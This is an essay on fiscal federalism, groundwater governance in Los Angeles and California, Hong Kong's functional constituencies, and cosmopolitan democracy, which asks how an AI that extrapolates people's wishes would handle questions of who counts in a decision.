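Simpson (2020) works through the first version of their model in a set of seminar slides, *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*. Each of two districts elects a representative, and each representative has an even chance of setting spending for both. Suppose each district would build 10 kilometres of road if it paid the full cost, and neither cares about the other's roads. The winner's district pays only half the cost through the shared tax, so the winner builds 20 kilometres at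 home and none in the other district. The result is bad even though no rule requires equal spending in both districts.

In Besley and Coate's second version, legislators cooperate to maximise their combined welfare. Voters undermine this by electing members whose preferences differ from their own. A voter who would want 10 kilometres of road at full cost wants 20 at half cost, and gets them by electing someone who is twice as keen on roads. Both districts do this, so each ends up with 20 kilometres and a tax bill that neither wanted. Lockwood shows that this incentive disappears, and central provision becomes fully efficient, if the legislature can tax the districts differently and use the taxes to compensate one district or the other.

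Lockwood also gives an example with three regions that could each have one local project. The projects in regions 1 and 2 are worth 1 each but cost 1.1 and 1.2. The one in region 3 is worth 2 and costs 1.3, so it is the only one worth building, and region 3 would build it if it decided and paid alone. In a national legislature that splits the cost of every project equally among the regions, regions 1 and 2 vote through their own projects because those two are the cheapest pair. Each pays about 0.77 for a project worth 1. Region 3 also pays about 0.77 but gets nothing, and the country is 0.3 worse off than if it had built nothing.

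Extrapolation would remove some of these problems. An AI that models people's wishes directly needs no elected representatives, so nobody can gain by electing an unusually keen one. Nor does anyone need the power to set the agenda, though a designer could easily bring that problem back. The version of CEV with a simulated parliament and a lottery for dictator is fairly similar to Besley and Coate's first legislature, in which chance decides whose district gets the roads.

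The conflict over costs is harder to remove, because it doesn't come from ignorance. A resident of region 1 can understand the whole example and still want a project for which other people pay two thirds. Perhaps she would give up that wish if she reflected for long enough, but nothing in the definition of extrapolated volition guarantees it. What happens then depends on how the AI combines wishes:

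- If it adds up gains and losses, it builds only the project in region 3.
- If it follows the majority, it builds the two bad projects, just as the legislature did.
- If it looks for coherence, as in CEV, it may well build nothing. Region 3 strongly opposes paying for the other two projects, and regions 1 and 2 mildly oppose paying for region 3's.

Letting region 3 decide on its own project and pay for it solves the problem under any of these rules. So there is still a case for local publics even when policy doesn't have to be uniform, but only if the AI doesn't simply add up welfare. A global AI could get the same result by charging region 3 for its project, since the other regions would then have no reason to object. That would follow the part of Olson's principle that says those who benefit should pay.

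Adding up welfare is also harder than the examples suggest. Lockwood's model measures everyone's gains in terms of the same private good, and the lake example assumes that noise in A and boating in B can be measured on the same scale. An AI that compared one person's considered love of silence with another's considered love of speedboats would have to choose the scale, and that choice could decide how many weekends each town gets.

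### Where matching runs out

Musgrave (1971) pointed out in *Economics of fiscal federalism* that the benefits of different services cover different areas, so matching governments to benefits requires overlapping jurisdictions. The people who drink from a river downstream of a factory, those who breathe its smoke and those who hear its night shift are three different groups. One way to serve them all is to create a separate government for each purpose, as parts of the United States do for water. Even then, the factory's single decision about whether to run at night affects all three groups.

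Effects also differ in size. In Lipscomb and Mobarak's model, pollution fades as it flows but never quite reaches zero, so the affected public has no natural end point along the river. A list of members must either include or exclude each person. If it stopped 200 kilometres downstream, it would count a family there and a family beside the outfall as equal members, but exclude a family one kilometre further on. Weighting people by how much a decision affects them avoids this cutoff. But a global base that adds up welfare already does this, because people whom a decision doesn't affect contribute nothing to the sum. The assignment rule is then redundant, unless some effects ought not to count at all.

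Moral concern about distant conduct is the main candidate. Suppose the speedboats are silent and the lake is a hundred kilometres wide, but many people in A sincerely believe that boating for pleasure on a Sunday is wrong. If the AI enters their distress as k, the formula cuts B's weekends of boating just as it did for noise. A monitoring station can measure a river's oxygen demand at the border regardless of what anyone thinks of the people upstream, but no instrument can measure indignation that way. Economists can ask people in A what they would pay to stop the boats, and an AI could model their feelings more closely than any survey, but both would measure only how strongly A objects, not whether the objection gives A a claim over what B does.

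Whoever writes the assignment rule has to decide which kinds of concern create membership before anyone can measure how far an effect reaches. A simple rule would count only physical effects and exclude what theorists call meddlesome preferences, which concern what happens inside another person's or public's own sphere. But that rule would treat a campaign against child labour in the next country exactly like a campaign against Sunday boating, because neither practice physically affects the campaigners.

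## Groundwater and special districts in the United States

People who pump from the same aquifer affect the water level in one another's wells. Anyone can measure that level, so groundwater raises few doubts about which kinds of concern should count. Coordination is a more practical problem. If each purpose gets its own government, as Musgrave's point about overlapping benefits suggests, a household may end up under half a dozen governments, and somebody has to coordinate their decisions.

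Many American reformers in the mid-twentieth century wanted to merge the towns and districts around a typical city into larger units. According to Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), critics called the existing arrangement a "crazy-quilt pattern". One name for the single dominant government they had in mind was "Gargantua". Ostrom and his colleagues called the existing arrangement polycentric, which Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* later restated as a system with many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of each other. These centres may still compete, sign contracts or take disputes to court, and if they do so regularly they can work as a system. Whether they do has to be checked case by case, and the groundwater basins around Los Angeles became one of the best-known cases.

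### Who pumped from West Basin

West Basin lies under 170 square miles of coastal Los Angeles County. Its fresh water seeps in underground from Central Basin, its inland neighbour. *Dividing the Waters* (Blomquist 1992) records that pumping reached 40,000 acre-feet a year by 1930 and passed 90,000 in the early 1950s, when only about 25,000 acre-feet of fresh water flowed in each year. (An acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres.) Seawater made up much of the difference, and by 1957 at least 400,000 acre-feet of it had entered the basin.

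By 1950, few of the pumpers were farmers. Industry used 48% of the water that year, towns 42% and irrigation 10%. Nineteen large producers pumped 84% of the groundwater, while 232 small ones pumped 5%. All of them stood to lose the basin, but a producer that cut back alone would have left cheap water for its neighbours. Elinor Ostrom studied the basin for her dissertation, *Public Entrepreneurship* (1965). In a passage that Erik Nordman quotes, she described the basic rule as "to take what you can get and keep what you can".

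In 1946 some of the producers formed the West Basin Water Association, which had no power to compel anyone. A member's dues and votes both depended on how much water it said it pumped. Members had a reason to report honestly, because understating the amount reduced their votes and overstating it raised their dues. The biggest pumpers also had the most votes, much as the biggest landowners do in water districts that weight votes by land.

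### Choosing the voters

Members of the association wanted another source of water before they cut back. The obvious source was the Metropolitan Water District, a regional wholesaler with far more Colorado River water than it could sell. It didn't want to admit towns one at a time, so West Basin needed a district of its own, and creating one required a vote.

Residents of the whole basin voted on the proposed district in January 1947. Voters in the beach towns, where wells were turning salty, supported it. Voters in the inland towns, which salt water had not yet reached, opposed paying for what they saw as the beach towns' problem, and they defeated the proposal. The association then drew a new boundary that left out Inglewood, Hawthorne and Gardena. In November, voters approved the smaller district by eight to one.

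This is another case of the boundary problem, which the association solved by choosing voters who agreed with it. The excluded towns didn't have to pay and could apply to join later, which made this less unfair. Gardena applied almost immediately. The mayor of Inglewood, who had campaigned against the first district, asked to join at the start of 1949. By the end of 1953 the district covered essentially the same area as the larger district that voters had rejected. An AI that extrapolated the inland residents' wishes in 1947 might well have found a majority for the larger district, since many of them came to support it once they saw that they needed the water.

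### Agreement under the threat of a court order

Imported water gave producers an alternative but didn't make them stop pumping. Three of them had asked a court in 1945 to limit everyone's pumping, and the case eventually drew in about 500 parties. In 1952 the state engineers investigating for the court recommended cutting pumping by two thirds, to 30,000 acre-feet a year. This alarmed the large producers enough that they negotiated.

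Their interim agreement cut pumping by about a quarter. It took effect only if the holders of 70% of the rights signed, so nobody risked cutting back alone. By February 1955, fifty producers with more than 80% of the rights had signed. After the first full year, the water had risen 5 to 15 feet across the south of the basin. A final judgment in 1961 gave 99 parties tradable rights totalling about 64,000 acre-feet a year. The state's Department of Water Resources acted as watermaster, recording what each party pumped and reporting it to the court.

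Hawthorne refused to sign either agreement and went on pumping cheap groundwater. It appealed against the judgment and lost in 1964. Meanwhile, the water level under the city kept falling, and Hawthorne was left with the highest pumping costs in the basin.

*Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma* (Blomquist and Ostrom, 1985) compares West Basin with a model in which people who share a fishery police themselves without any public institutions. Each threatens to overfish forever if anyone overfishes once. The threat works only if they know everything about the stock, communicate freely, have identical interests and can monitor the total catch perfectly at no cost. West Basin's pumpers met none of these conditions, but public institutions brought them closer to doing so. The state's engineers supplied the facts and the watermaster did the monitoring, while the pumpers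 largely designed the agreement themselves.

Extrapolating the producers' wishes would also supply the facts, but missing facts were only part of the problem. A well-informed oil company still had reason to want everyone else to cut back first. An AI that acted on each producer's idealised wishes separately could have emptied the basin faster, while one that combined them could have cut everyone's pumping at the same time.

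### When the basin was too small

Fresh water flows from Central Basin across West Basin's inland edge only where the water level is higher on the Central Basin side. As West Basin recovered and its level rose, while pumping lowered Central Basin's, the inflow fell from about 30,700 acre-feet in 1947–48 to 18,000 in 1955–56. In a few places the flow reversed, so West Basin's users were paying to save water that their neighbours could pump.

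The two basins' water associations campaigned for a state law allowing a new kind of district, and in 1959 voters approved the Central and West Basin Water Replenishment District by four to one. It covers all of West Basin and nearly all of Central Basin. It taxes each acre-foot pumped, initially at $3.19, and spends most of the money on water to refill the basins. This arrangement comes close to Olson's fiscal equivalence. Before the vote, the state engineer had to check that everyone inside the boundary would benefit directly. The law requires the district to contract work out to any existing agency that can do it, so the county runs the ponds where water soaks into the ground and the coastal wells that inject fresh water to keep out seawater.

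| Body | Whom it covers | What it does | Where its money came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water association | Producers that chose to join | Negotiates | Dues based on pumping |
| Municipal water district | Residents of the member towns | Buys imported water | Property tax and water sales |
| Court and watermaster | Parties to the lawsuit | Limit and record pumping | Charges to the parties, for about half the watermaster's costs |
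| Replenishment district | Residents of nearly all of both basins | Pays to refill the basins | Tax on pumping |
| County flood control district | Los Angeles County, with special tax zones | Runs the ponds and injection wells | Property tax, then payments from the replenishment district |

By about 1990, water levels in most of West Basin had stabilised and the barrier had almost stopped new seawater from coming in. But about 600,000 acre-feet of salt water remained behind the barrier and was moving inland by 300 feet a year. The lawsuit had taken 16 years, cost millions of dollars and driven some small pumpers out.

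The recovery also relied on imported water, much of it from the Colorado River. West Basin imported about 18,000 acre-feet in 1933 and 276,000 in 1990, when groundwater supplied only 15% of the water it used. A public defined by the aquifer could agree to pump less from it because river water was available instead, but people who lived along the river had no vote in West Basin.

### When local agencies fail

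California's 2014 Sustainable Groundwater Management Act (SGMA) tries to get similar results in basins where users haven't organised themselves. Local agencies must write plans to end overpumping, by 2040 in the worst basins. If a plan is inadequate, the State Water Resources Control Board can put the basin on probation, and most pumpers must then report how much they take and pay the state a fee. The local agencies keep their powers, and the Board is supposed to withdraw once they are on track.

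This is a form of subsidiarity in which the smaller unit must prove its competence by a deadline. Most local agencies have avoided state intervention so far. According to the State Water Board's *Kern County Subbasin avoids probation under SGMA and returns to DWR oversight*, agencies in more than 90 basins had submitted plans by 2022, and the state has referred seven basins to the Board since 2023. One of the seven, Delta-Mendota, had 23 agencies. The Board's *Delta-Mendota Subbasin exits state intervention, returns to DWR oversight* reports that their plans were inconsistent in key areas. The agencies aligned the plans in 2024, and the Board is no longer considering probation.

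In April 2024, California's State Water Board put its first basin on probation: Tulare Lake, a farming area in the San Joaquin Valley. The county farm bureau sued a month later, and a trial court stopped the Board's work there until an appeal court overturned the order. Growers first had to report their pumping in May 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *For the first time, California growers have to say how much groundwater they're taking* (2026) reports that by then parts of Tulare Lake and the neighbouring Tule basin had sunk by more than six feet since 2015, and that the two basins together lost about 213,000 acre-feet of groundwater in 2025. The lawsuit continues, and the State Water Board's *Tulare Lake Subbasin Updates* (2026) reports that in August the trial court barred enforcement again, but only in the territories of two local agencies.

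Part of the dispute is over whether the state should judge each agency separately or the basin as a whole. Eight agencies in the Tule basin asked for exemptions as "good actors", and the State Water Board refused (California Farm Bureau, *State Water Board Denies Tule Subbasin Relief Request Ahead of May 1 Reporting Deadline*, 2026). The Board has some reason to treat an aquifer as one unit, since a careful agency's land can sink because of pumping next door. But growers under a well-run agency then pay the same fees as everyone else.

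Overpumping also hurts people who live inside the basin and use little water. State regulators warn that hundreds of household wells could go dry, and the Los Angeles Times' *California puts another farm area on groundwater probation* (2024) reports that advocates for rural drinking water supported intervention in Tule. These households are already inside the basin's boundary, so a better boundary wouldn't help them. They needed someone outside the basin who could overrule the people running it.

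### Nested levels and single-task bodies

Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks, in *Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (2003), distinguish two types of multi-level government. In Type I, a few general-purpose governments nest inside each other, and their boundaries rarely change. In Type II, each body has one task, bodies overlap freely, and people create or abolish them as tasks change. Type I limits the need for coordination by keeping the number of governments small, and Type II by separating tasks so that one body's decisions hardly affect another's. That separation failed when West Basin's conservation began to benefit pumpers in Central Basin, and the users had to create another body to deal with this spillover.

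Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger extended Type II in *The New Democratic Federalism for Europe* (1999). They proposed functional, overlapping, competing jurisdictions (FOCJ), each of which would perform one task under its own democratic control and levy its own taxes. Two of them could offer the same service in the same place. A town, or sometimes a single household, could leave a badly run school jurisdiction for another without moving, and would then pay its taxes to the new one. Frey and Eichenberger expected the threat of exit to make these bodies spend carefully.

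Exit is a useful check on a body that can stop serving people who leave, as a school can. But a pumper who left the replenishment district would still draw water that others had paid to put in the aquifer. In 1948, a director of the Metropolitan Water District similarly warned a legislative committee that areas outside a district might "hitchhike" to water without paying.

### The tax base as another aquifer

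The United States has many single-task governments, though most residents can leave one only by moving. In its 2022 Census of Governments, the Census Bureau counted 90,837 local governments, including 39,555 special districts and 12,546 independent school districts.

Turnout in these districts' elections is often below 10%. Those who vote tend to be the people with most to gain from the service, such as its employees and heaviest users, while everyone in the district pays. In *Imperfect Union* (2009), Christopher Berry found higher local taxes and spending in counties where more districts overlapped. An earlier article of his put the effect at roughly ten cents on the dollar. This may be partly because people who want more services also create more districts, but the mechanism he proposes is plausible. The districts share a tax base much as West Basin's pumpers shared an aquifer, and each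 draws on it without considering how its levy affects the others.

West Basin had the beginnings of this problem too. In the mid-1950s, a property owner there paid taxes to the Metropolitan Water District and the municipal water district, plus 2 cents per $100 of assessed value for refilling the basins and 5 cents for the barrier against seawater. Each levy had a good purpose, but none of these bodies was responsible for the owner's total bill.

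Suppose three districts in one town run the library, the swimming pool and the parks. A levy of s million dollars for one service gives its users a benefit worth 8s − s²/2. A total levy of T costs the town's taxpayers T²/2, because each extra dollar of tax is harder to spare than the last. A single council would spend 2 million on each service, for a net gain of 42 − 18 = 24. If each district instead sets its levy as though it were the only one, each spends 4 million, for a total levy of 12 million. The services are then worth 72 to their users and cost taxpayers 72, so the net gain is zero.

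### Single-issue publics for an AI

Low turnout would not matter to an AI that extrapolates wishes, since it can count everyone in a base whether or not they vote. It can also account for what the other bases spend. If each of the three bases includes every taxpayer in the town, this solves the problem, because each base then weighs the true cost of one more dollar and all three settle on 2 million.

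A functional public usually includes only the people who use the service, though. Let each service have a different third of the town as its users, and let them pay a third of the taxes. Each base then raises its spending until

8 − s − T/3 = 0

With three identical bases, T is 3s, so each group spends 4 million and the net gain is again zero. Although the AI has counted every user and predicted every levy correctly, others still pay two thirds of each group's bill, as in Lockwood's three regions. A rule that lets swimmers make the decisions about the pool deliberately creates the same problem that low turnout creates unintentionally in American districts.

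The same thing can happen without money if the bases draw on the same land, electricity or hours of the AI's work. It can also happen between separate AIs that each answer to one community. One remedy is for all taxpayers to set the total first and let the bases divide it, which places a general-purpose public above the single-issue ones. Another is to make each base pay for what it uses, like the replenishment district's tax on pumping, although this works badly for services for people who can't afford them. A single AI serving all three bases could predict the overspending. But if it is instructed to follow each base on that base's own issue, it has no authority to cut the swimmers' budget for the sake of the other taxpayers.

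## Hong Kong's functional constituencies

The bodies that govern groundwater around Los Angeles each formed around a resource. A functional public can also form around an occupation, as with the guilds that Pius XI wanted to rebuild. Since 1985, Hong Kong has given trades and professions their own seats in its legislature.

### The case for representation by function

The English socialist G. D. H. Cole made the best-known argument for such seats in *Social Theory* (1920). He thought nobody can represent another person in everything. A member of parliament has to speak for a whole district on coal, schools and divorce, though its residents may agree about none of them. But a miner can represent other miners on how to run a pit, because they share an interest in it and know the work. In a sceptical review, the Spectator (1920) quoted Cole's conclusion that "all true and democratic representation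 is functional representation."

Cole wanted producers to share power with consumers. A miner would also vote as a consumer, for separate councils that dealt with shops and public utilities. Local, regional and national communes would bring these bodies together. Each vote would cover one function, so a miner's delegate would have no special say over schools.

### Who votes in Hong Kong

The British colonial government created the first 12 functional seats, several of which went to established bodies such as the General Chamber of Commerce and the Medical Association. Voters first elected some members directly in 1991. In 1995 the last governor, Chris Patten, abolished voting by companies and added nine broad constituencies, which raised the functional electorate to over 1.1 million. After the handover to China in 1997, the new government restored corporate voting, and the electorate fell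 below 140,000.

In insurance, the change moved the vote from employees to their employers. In 1995, a claims clerk could vote in a constituency of 171,534 people who worked in finance, property and business services. The insurance constituency that replaced it in 1998 had fewer than 200 voters, all of them insurers.

Beijing overhauled the system in 2021. The Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau's *The Amended Annex I and Annex II to Basic Law* (2021) sets out the rules before and after the overhaul. The Election Committee in the table has 1,500 members, drawn largely from business, the professions and bodies linked to the mainland.

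| Elections | Functional seats | Directly elected seats | Election Committee seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| 2004 and 2008 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 2012 and 2016 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 2021 and 2025 | 30 | 20 | 40 |

In 2012 and 2016, everyone who had no other functional vote could vote for five of the functional seats, so almost every voter had both a geographical and a functional vote. The overhaul abolished those five seats. The Electoral Affairs Commission's *Breakdown of Electors in the Final Register of Functional Constituencies* lists 185,277 individuals and 8,397 organisations with functional votes in 2025. The individuals elected nine members and the organisations elected 21. Those 21 include the three labour members, who are chosen by 937 organisations rather than directly by workers.

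The smallest electorates would fit in a lecture hall, as the Electoral Affairs Commission's *2025 Legislative Council General Election Results of Election* makes plain:

| Constituency | Registered voters | Votes for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 74,987 individuals | 13,759 |
| Social welfare | 11,479 individuals | 2,179 |
| Wholesale and retail | 1,804 organisations | 827 |
| Catering | 136 organisations | 101 |
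| Finance | 112 organisations | 42 |
| Technology and innovation | 71 organisations | 65 |

One vote in the technology and innovation constituency carried about as much weight as a thousand teachers' votes. Corporate voting also lets one person control several votes. Hong Kong Human Rights Monitor, a campaign group, calculated in 1998 that one property developer and his companies held 3–4% of the votes in the real-estate constituency.

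Candidates in small constituencies often won unopposed. Fourteen functional members did so in 2008, and four of them were later among the six members who voted least often in the council, according to the South China Morning Post's *Easy come*. About a third of functional seats were uncontested in 2012. All were contested in December 2025, but by then each candidate needed nominations from all five sectors of the Election Committee and had to pass a review that included a police national-security check. Turnout in that election was 31.9% for the directly elected seats, 40.09% for the functional seats and 99.45% in the Election Committee, according to the government news service's *1.3m vote in LegCo election* (2025).

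### What functional members blocked

Hong Kong's functional members vote on every question that comes before the council, which is a large departure from Cole. Until 2021 they could also, as a group, veto bills, motions and amendments from individual members, because these needed separate majorities among functional members and directly elected members. Abstentions counted against these proposals. Government bills needed only a simple majority of the members present.

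Smyth, Bianco and Chan (2019) studied the effect of this rule in *Legislative Rules in Electoral Authoritarian Regimes*. They used recorded votes to place each member on two scales, one for views on democratic reform and one for views on economic regulation. They then estimated which policies a majority of directly elected members could pass and defend against rival proposals, and did the same for functional members. In the council elected in 2012, the two sets of policies did not overlap, so almost no policy could satisfy a majority of each group.

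The voting record fits this. Smyth and her colleagues analysed 629 recorded votes from 2008–2010 and 2012–2014. Government proposals were almost certain to pass, while members' amendments to them almost always failed. Motions, which express an opinion but cannot change policy or spending, had roughly a 50% chance of passing if they came from the largest pro-Beijing party and 20% if they came from the opposition Democratic Party. Part of that gap arose because government supporters tended to propose uncontroversial motions, such as praise for traditional medicine.

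These figures don't show how many measures failed only because of the separate majorities, since the government's allies outnumbered the opposition in the whole council and would have voted down many of its amendments anyway. The South China Morning Post's *'Split voting' and abstentions kill record number of Legco proposals* reports a more direct count by a local monitoring group, which found that 98 motions failed in one session that would otherwise have passed. On the day the group published its count, functional members blocked a motion to investigate how the government had awarded television licences, although the directly elected members supported it. The motion's sponsor, Charles Mok, held the functional seat for information technology.

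The 2021 overhaul regrouped the members, so a member's bill now needs one majority from the 40 members chosen by the Election Committee and another from the functional and directly elected members together. Functional members outnumber directly elected ones by 30 to 20 in the second group, so they can still block a bill if they vote together.

### Business interests and Beijing

Two things may have gone wrong in Hong Kong. A trade can use its seat to serve itself at other people's expense, or a government can use the seat to control the legislature, whatever the trade wants. An AI that consulted functional publics might avoid the second problem and still have the first.

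Hong Kong had narrow electorates before Beijing took control, as the British gave business associations their own seats in 1985. Functional seats did not always suit Beijing. Lawyers, teachers, accountants and social workers voted as individuals, and all four groups had elected pro-democracy members. Young (2016) pointed out that only 5,650 of the 82,973 people who worked in or owned information-technology businesses could vote in that constituency, but even this small electorate chose Mok. In 2021 Beijing replaced it with the constituency of 71 organisations, many of them state-approved research centres or public bodies. Turnout that year was 98.96% in a new constituency for mainland enterprises and 18.27% in social welfare, according to The Standard's *Highs and lows mark functional constituencies races*.

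So Beijing got reliable members by changing who could vote and who could stand. Representation by occupation did not produce them unaided.

The two problems are harder to tell apart in a particular vote. When members of the new council proposed amendments on working hours, the member for catering called them an attempt to revive standard hours and warned of labour shortages. An industrial member also objected. The Standard reported that the council rejected one amendment by 32 votes to 12, with 31 abstentions. Members who voted against it may have been protecting employers or simply following the government, whose labour minister also opposed rigid rules.

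In September 2025, the council voted 71 to 14 against a government bill to give limited rights to same-sex couples who had registered their partnerships overseas. Leung (2025), in *Hong Kong’s Legislative Council votes down same-sex partnership bill*, calls it the first government bill to fail since the opposition disappeared from the council. The vetted members evidently don't follow every instruction from the Hong Kong government, though they might follow one from Beijing. On Cole's principle, the members for insurance and catering should not have voted on the bill, because it had nothing to do with their trades.

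### One vote per hundred dollars of land

The Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District in California avoids this objection, at least in theory, because it only stores and distributes water for farms. Only landowners, including companies and people who lived elsewhere, could vote for its directors, and they had one vote for every $100 of their land's assessed value. The district covered 193,000 acres and had 77 residents, including 18 children. Most of the residents worked for one of the four companies that farmed 85% of the land.

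Some landowners, a tenant farmer and other residents argued that this denied them the equal protection of the laws. The US Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three in *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Water District* (1973). Justice Rehnquist, for the majority, held that the rule of one person, one vote did not apply to a body with such a limited purpose, whose work affected landowners far more than anyone else. The district ran no schools, police or hospitals, and it charged its costs to the land in proportion to the benefit. For one project, the J.G. Boswell Company had 37,825 votes and a bill of $817,685, while three smallholders had one vote each and a combined bill of $46.

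Rehnquist accepted that the district's work might affect residents too, but thought this argument would cover too many people, since water charges raise the price of food and so affect shoppers in distant cities to some extent. He added that the landowners might never have agreed to form the district, and put their land up as security for its debts, without a dominant voice in it. Tenants could bargain for a proxy vote when they signed a lease.

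Justice Douglas, dissenting, described the flood of 1969. In 1952 the district had escaped a flood because water from the Kern River went into the bed of Buena Vista Lake instead. In 1969 the board voted 6–4 to shelve a motion to start the same diversion. Boswell had a long lease on farmland in the Buena Vista basin, and flooding it would have disrupted the next season's crops. The water covered 88,000 acres of the Tulare Lake district and crested 15½ feet above the level of the house of a resident named Ellison, who had no vote because he owned no farmland.

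Boswell owned about a third of the district's land, but each division elected its own director, and Douglas wrote that the company had enough votes to elect a majority of the board. The district hadn't held an election since 1947. The majority opinion treats flood control as incidental to storing water and does not describe the 6–4 vote.

Rehnquist's reasoning is close to Olson's fiscal equivalence, since those who pay for a project and benefit from it also decide on it. This works well enough for canals, where Boswell's votes matched its share of the cost, but those votes bore no relation to the harm other people would suffer in a flood. Rehnquist's point about food shoppers is a fair reason not to include everyone with any stake, but it hardly justifies excluding a man whose house lies below the flood line.

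### Senators and fishers

Ireland's constitution of 1937 also drew on Catholic ideas about vocational bodies. It reserves 43 of the Senate's 60 seats for five panels with knowledge of fields such as agriculture, labour and education. But local councillors, members of the lower house and outgoing senators elect the panel members. Nearly all of these electors belong to political parties, and so do most of the winners. The panels protect the Senate from capture by farmers or manufacturers mainly because those groups don't choose its members.

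The eight regional councils that draft fishing rules for American federal waters follow Cole's idea more closely. Most of their appointed members have come from commercial or recreational fishing, because Congress wanted people who knew the fisheries. Members can have a financial interest if they disclose it, but they may not vote on a decision that would significantly affect that interest. Federal rules generally set the limit at 10% of the fishery, so someone whose company takes 8% of the catch can vote on next year's rules. A 2006 law narrowed the councils' role by barring them from setting a catch limit above the level their scientific advisers recommend, so they now mostly argue about how to divide the catch.

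### Four routes to capture

An AI that extrapolated the wishes of a functional public would remove a good deal of ordinary lobbying. There would be no candidates to fund, vet or dissuade from standing, and members would be harder to mislead. But there are four ways to capture such a body before the AI consults anyone's wishes, and extrapolation prevents none of them.

1. Someone decides who is on the roll. The AI would get one answer about technology policy from 82,973 people in the industry and probably another from the heads of 71 institutions. Perfect knowledge of either group's wishes would not tell it which group to ask.
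2. Someone decides whether organisations count as members. An insurance company has no mind that could know more or think longer, so the AI would have to extrapolate its directors, its shareholders or its staff. If it took the company's wish to be profit, extrapolation would only make the company better at pursuing profit.
3. Someone sets the weights. An AI could count every person equally or by the land they own, and it could fully inform Boswell's owners without reducing their 37,825 votes. A rule that weights wishes by strength, as CEV does, may also favour whoever has most money at stake.
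4. Someone decides which questions belong to the body. The Tulare board took a decision about whose land and homes would flood because it was in charge of water storage. A designer could also slice a decision into parts to choose its public.

Hong Kong's government used the first two routes in 1998, when it gave insurance companies the votes that their workers had held. In Tulare Lake, all four routes were available at once.

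A defender of functional publics might reply that members who had heard more arguments, as well as more facts, would care about outsiders. An employer who fully understood what a seventy-hour week does to a cook might stop opposing limits on working hours.

Some members probably would change their minds, but the outsiders' protection would depend on how far. Suppose diverting a flood would cost the members $4 million and save non-members $10 million, and that members give each dollar of harm to outsiders a weight w compared with a dollar of their own. They divert the water only if

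10w > 4

so w has to exceed 0.4. If the diversion would cost members $9 million, w has to exceed 0.9, although diverting is still the better choice for everyone taken together. Members who cared half as much about outsiders as about themselves would prevent the worst decisions and still get many of the closer ones wrong.

Ignorance also seems a poor explanation for what happened at Tulare Lake. The directors had the example of 1952 and presumably knew where the water would go. More information might only have given Boswell a better estimate of what it would lose on its lease.

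The reply also weakens the case for a functional public. Cole's argument rested on shared knowledge and shared interests. Extrapolation gives outsiders the same knowledge, so only shared interests remain as a reason to consult a trade separately, and shared interests lead to capture. If extrapolated members would weigh outsiders' interests as heavily as their own, the AI would lose little by adding outsiders to the roll. If they wouldn't, the roll needs to include someone in Ellison's position.

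## Cosmopolitan democracy and its tests for widening the public

The all-affected principle gives everyone whose interests a decision affects a say in making it, so Ellison would have had a vote at Tulare Lake. The American political scientist Robert Dahl called this very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but was uneasy about where it led. The philosopher Robert Goodin repeats Dahl's story of a Latin American friend who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much (in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, edited by Bowman, 2022). Dahl told readers not to dismiss the idea as absurd.

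The British political theorist David Held tried to turn the principle into a system of government, which he called cosmopolitan democracy, in *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995). His later book *Cosmopolitanism* (2010) gives climate change and water shortages as examples of problems that increasingly cross borders, while the means of dealing with them remain weak.

### Held's three tests

Held wanted assemblies at every level from the town to the world, including parliaments for whole regions and eventually a global one. He also proposed cross-border referendums in which the electorate would depend on the issue. A common body of law would protect the same basic rights at every level. To decide where an issue belongs, he set three tests:

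1. Extensiveness: how many people, inside and outside a given territory, does the issue significantly affect?
2. Intensity: how severely does it affect them?
3. Comparative efficiency: could a lower level deal with it adequately? If so, the higher level should leave it alone.

The third test is a form of subsidiarity. The first two concern whom the issue affects, and they can identify a public that no existing government serves.

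Under these tests, a school district can clearly decide whether nine-year-olds should learn long division, since the question matters a good deal to a few thousand pupils and the district can settle it. History lessons are harder, because a textbook that presents a neighbouring country's people as hereditary enemies may eventually do them serious harm. Under the first two tests, the public then includes that country. Under the third, the decision may still stay where it is, since governments can cooperate without a joint authority. France and Germany published a shared history textbook in 2006, and each kept control of its own schools.

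Held's first two tests, how many people a decision affects and how severely, can conflict. Suppose a dam on a shared river would flood the homes of 3,000 villagers and make electricity slightly cheaper for five million people in two countries. If the public includes everyone affected, it covers both countries and the villagers have 0.06% of the votes. If it includes only those severely affected, it consists of the villagers alone, and they would refuse the dam even if its benefits were enormous. Held's tests determine how far a public should extend, but not how much each member should count. In the larger public, the villagers would have to rely on the common law of rights, which might give them compensation but probably not a veto.

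For greenhouse emissions, the answer depends on what counts as one decision. A coal power station that emits 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year adds about one ten-thousandth to the world total. It affects everyone alive, but hardly anyone noticeably. If such stations were judged one at a time, they would all fail the test of intensity and each country would license its own, but together they would easily pass. Under the third test, a global public would set the total, because no country can limit the world's emissions alone, while a village could still decide how to heat its school within its share. But someone would have to divide the total into shares, and that decision affects everyone too.

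Lupel (2005), in *Tasks of a Global Civil Society*, describes a "Boundary Court" that would settle disputes about which level should decide an issue, and notes critics' worry that cosmopolitan judges would gain extraordinary power. An AI could measure better than a court how many people a decision affects and how severely, but it would still need someone to say how many mild effects outweigh one severe one. If the AI chose that number itself and also carried out the decisions, it would have the powers of both the court and the government.

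Lupel also objects that many people would not freely choose Held's order, so setting it up would probably take coercion. A sufficiently powerful AI could impose the system without persuading any government, which would remove the practical obstacle but make the moral objection stronger.

### Pogge and Macdonald

In a 1992 article, the philosopher Thomas Pogge proposed dispersing sovereignty vertically. States would lose some authority to larger units and some to smaller ones, until no level dominated the rest. People would govern themselves as citizens of a neighbourhood, a province, a state and the world, and divide their loyalties among them. Pogge thought this would make wars less likely, because there would be less to gain from controlling a state, and would make oppression harder, because other levels could intervene. He also expected it to help with global poverty and environmental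 damage. He rejected the objection that some body must have the last word on everything, arguing that constitutional democracies already divide power without one.

Pogge held that everyone whom a decision "significantly and legitimately" affects should have a roughly equal opportunity to influence it. He added "legitimately" to exclude someone who demands a vote on whether homosexuality is allowed anywhere in the world because the thought of it distresses him. The word would also exclude the people across the lake who object to Sunday boating. Pogge's example is easy because most of his readers already thought such distress should not count, but "legitimately" doesn't settle harder cases, such as child labour abroad.

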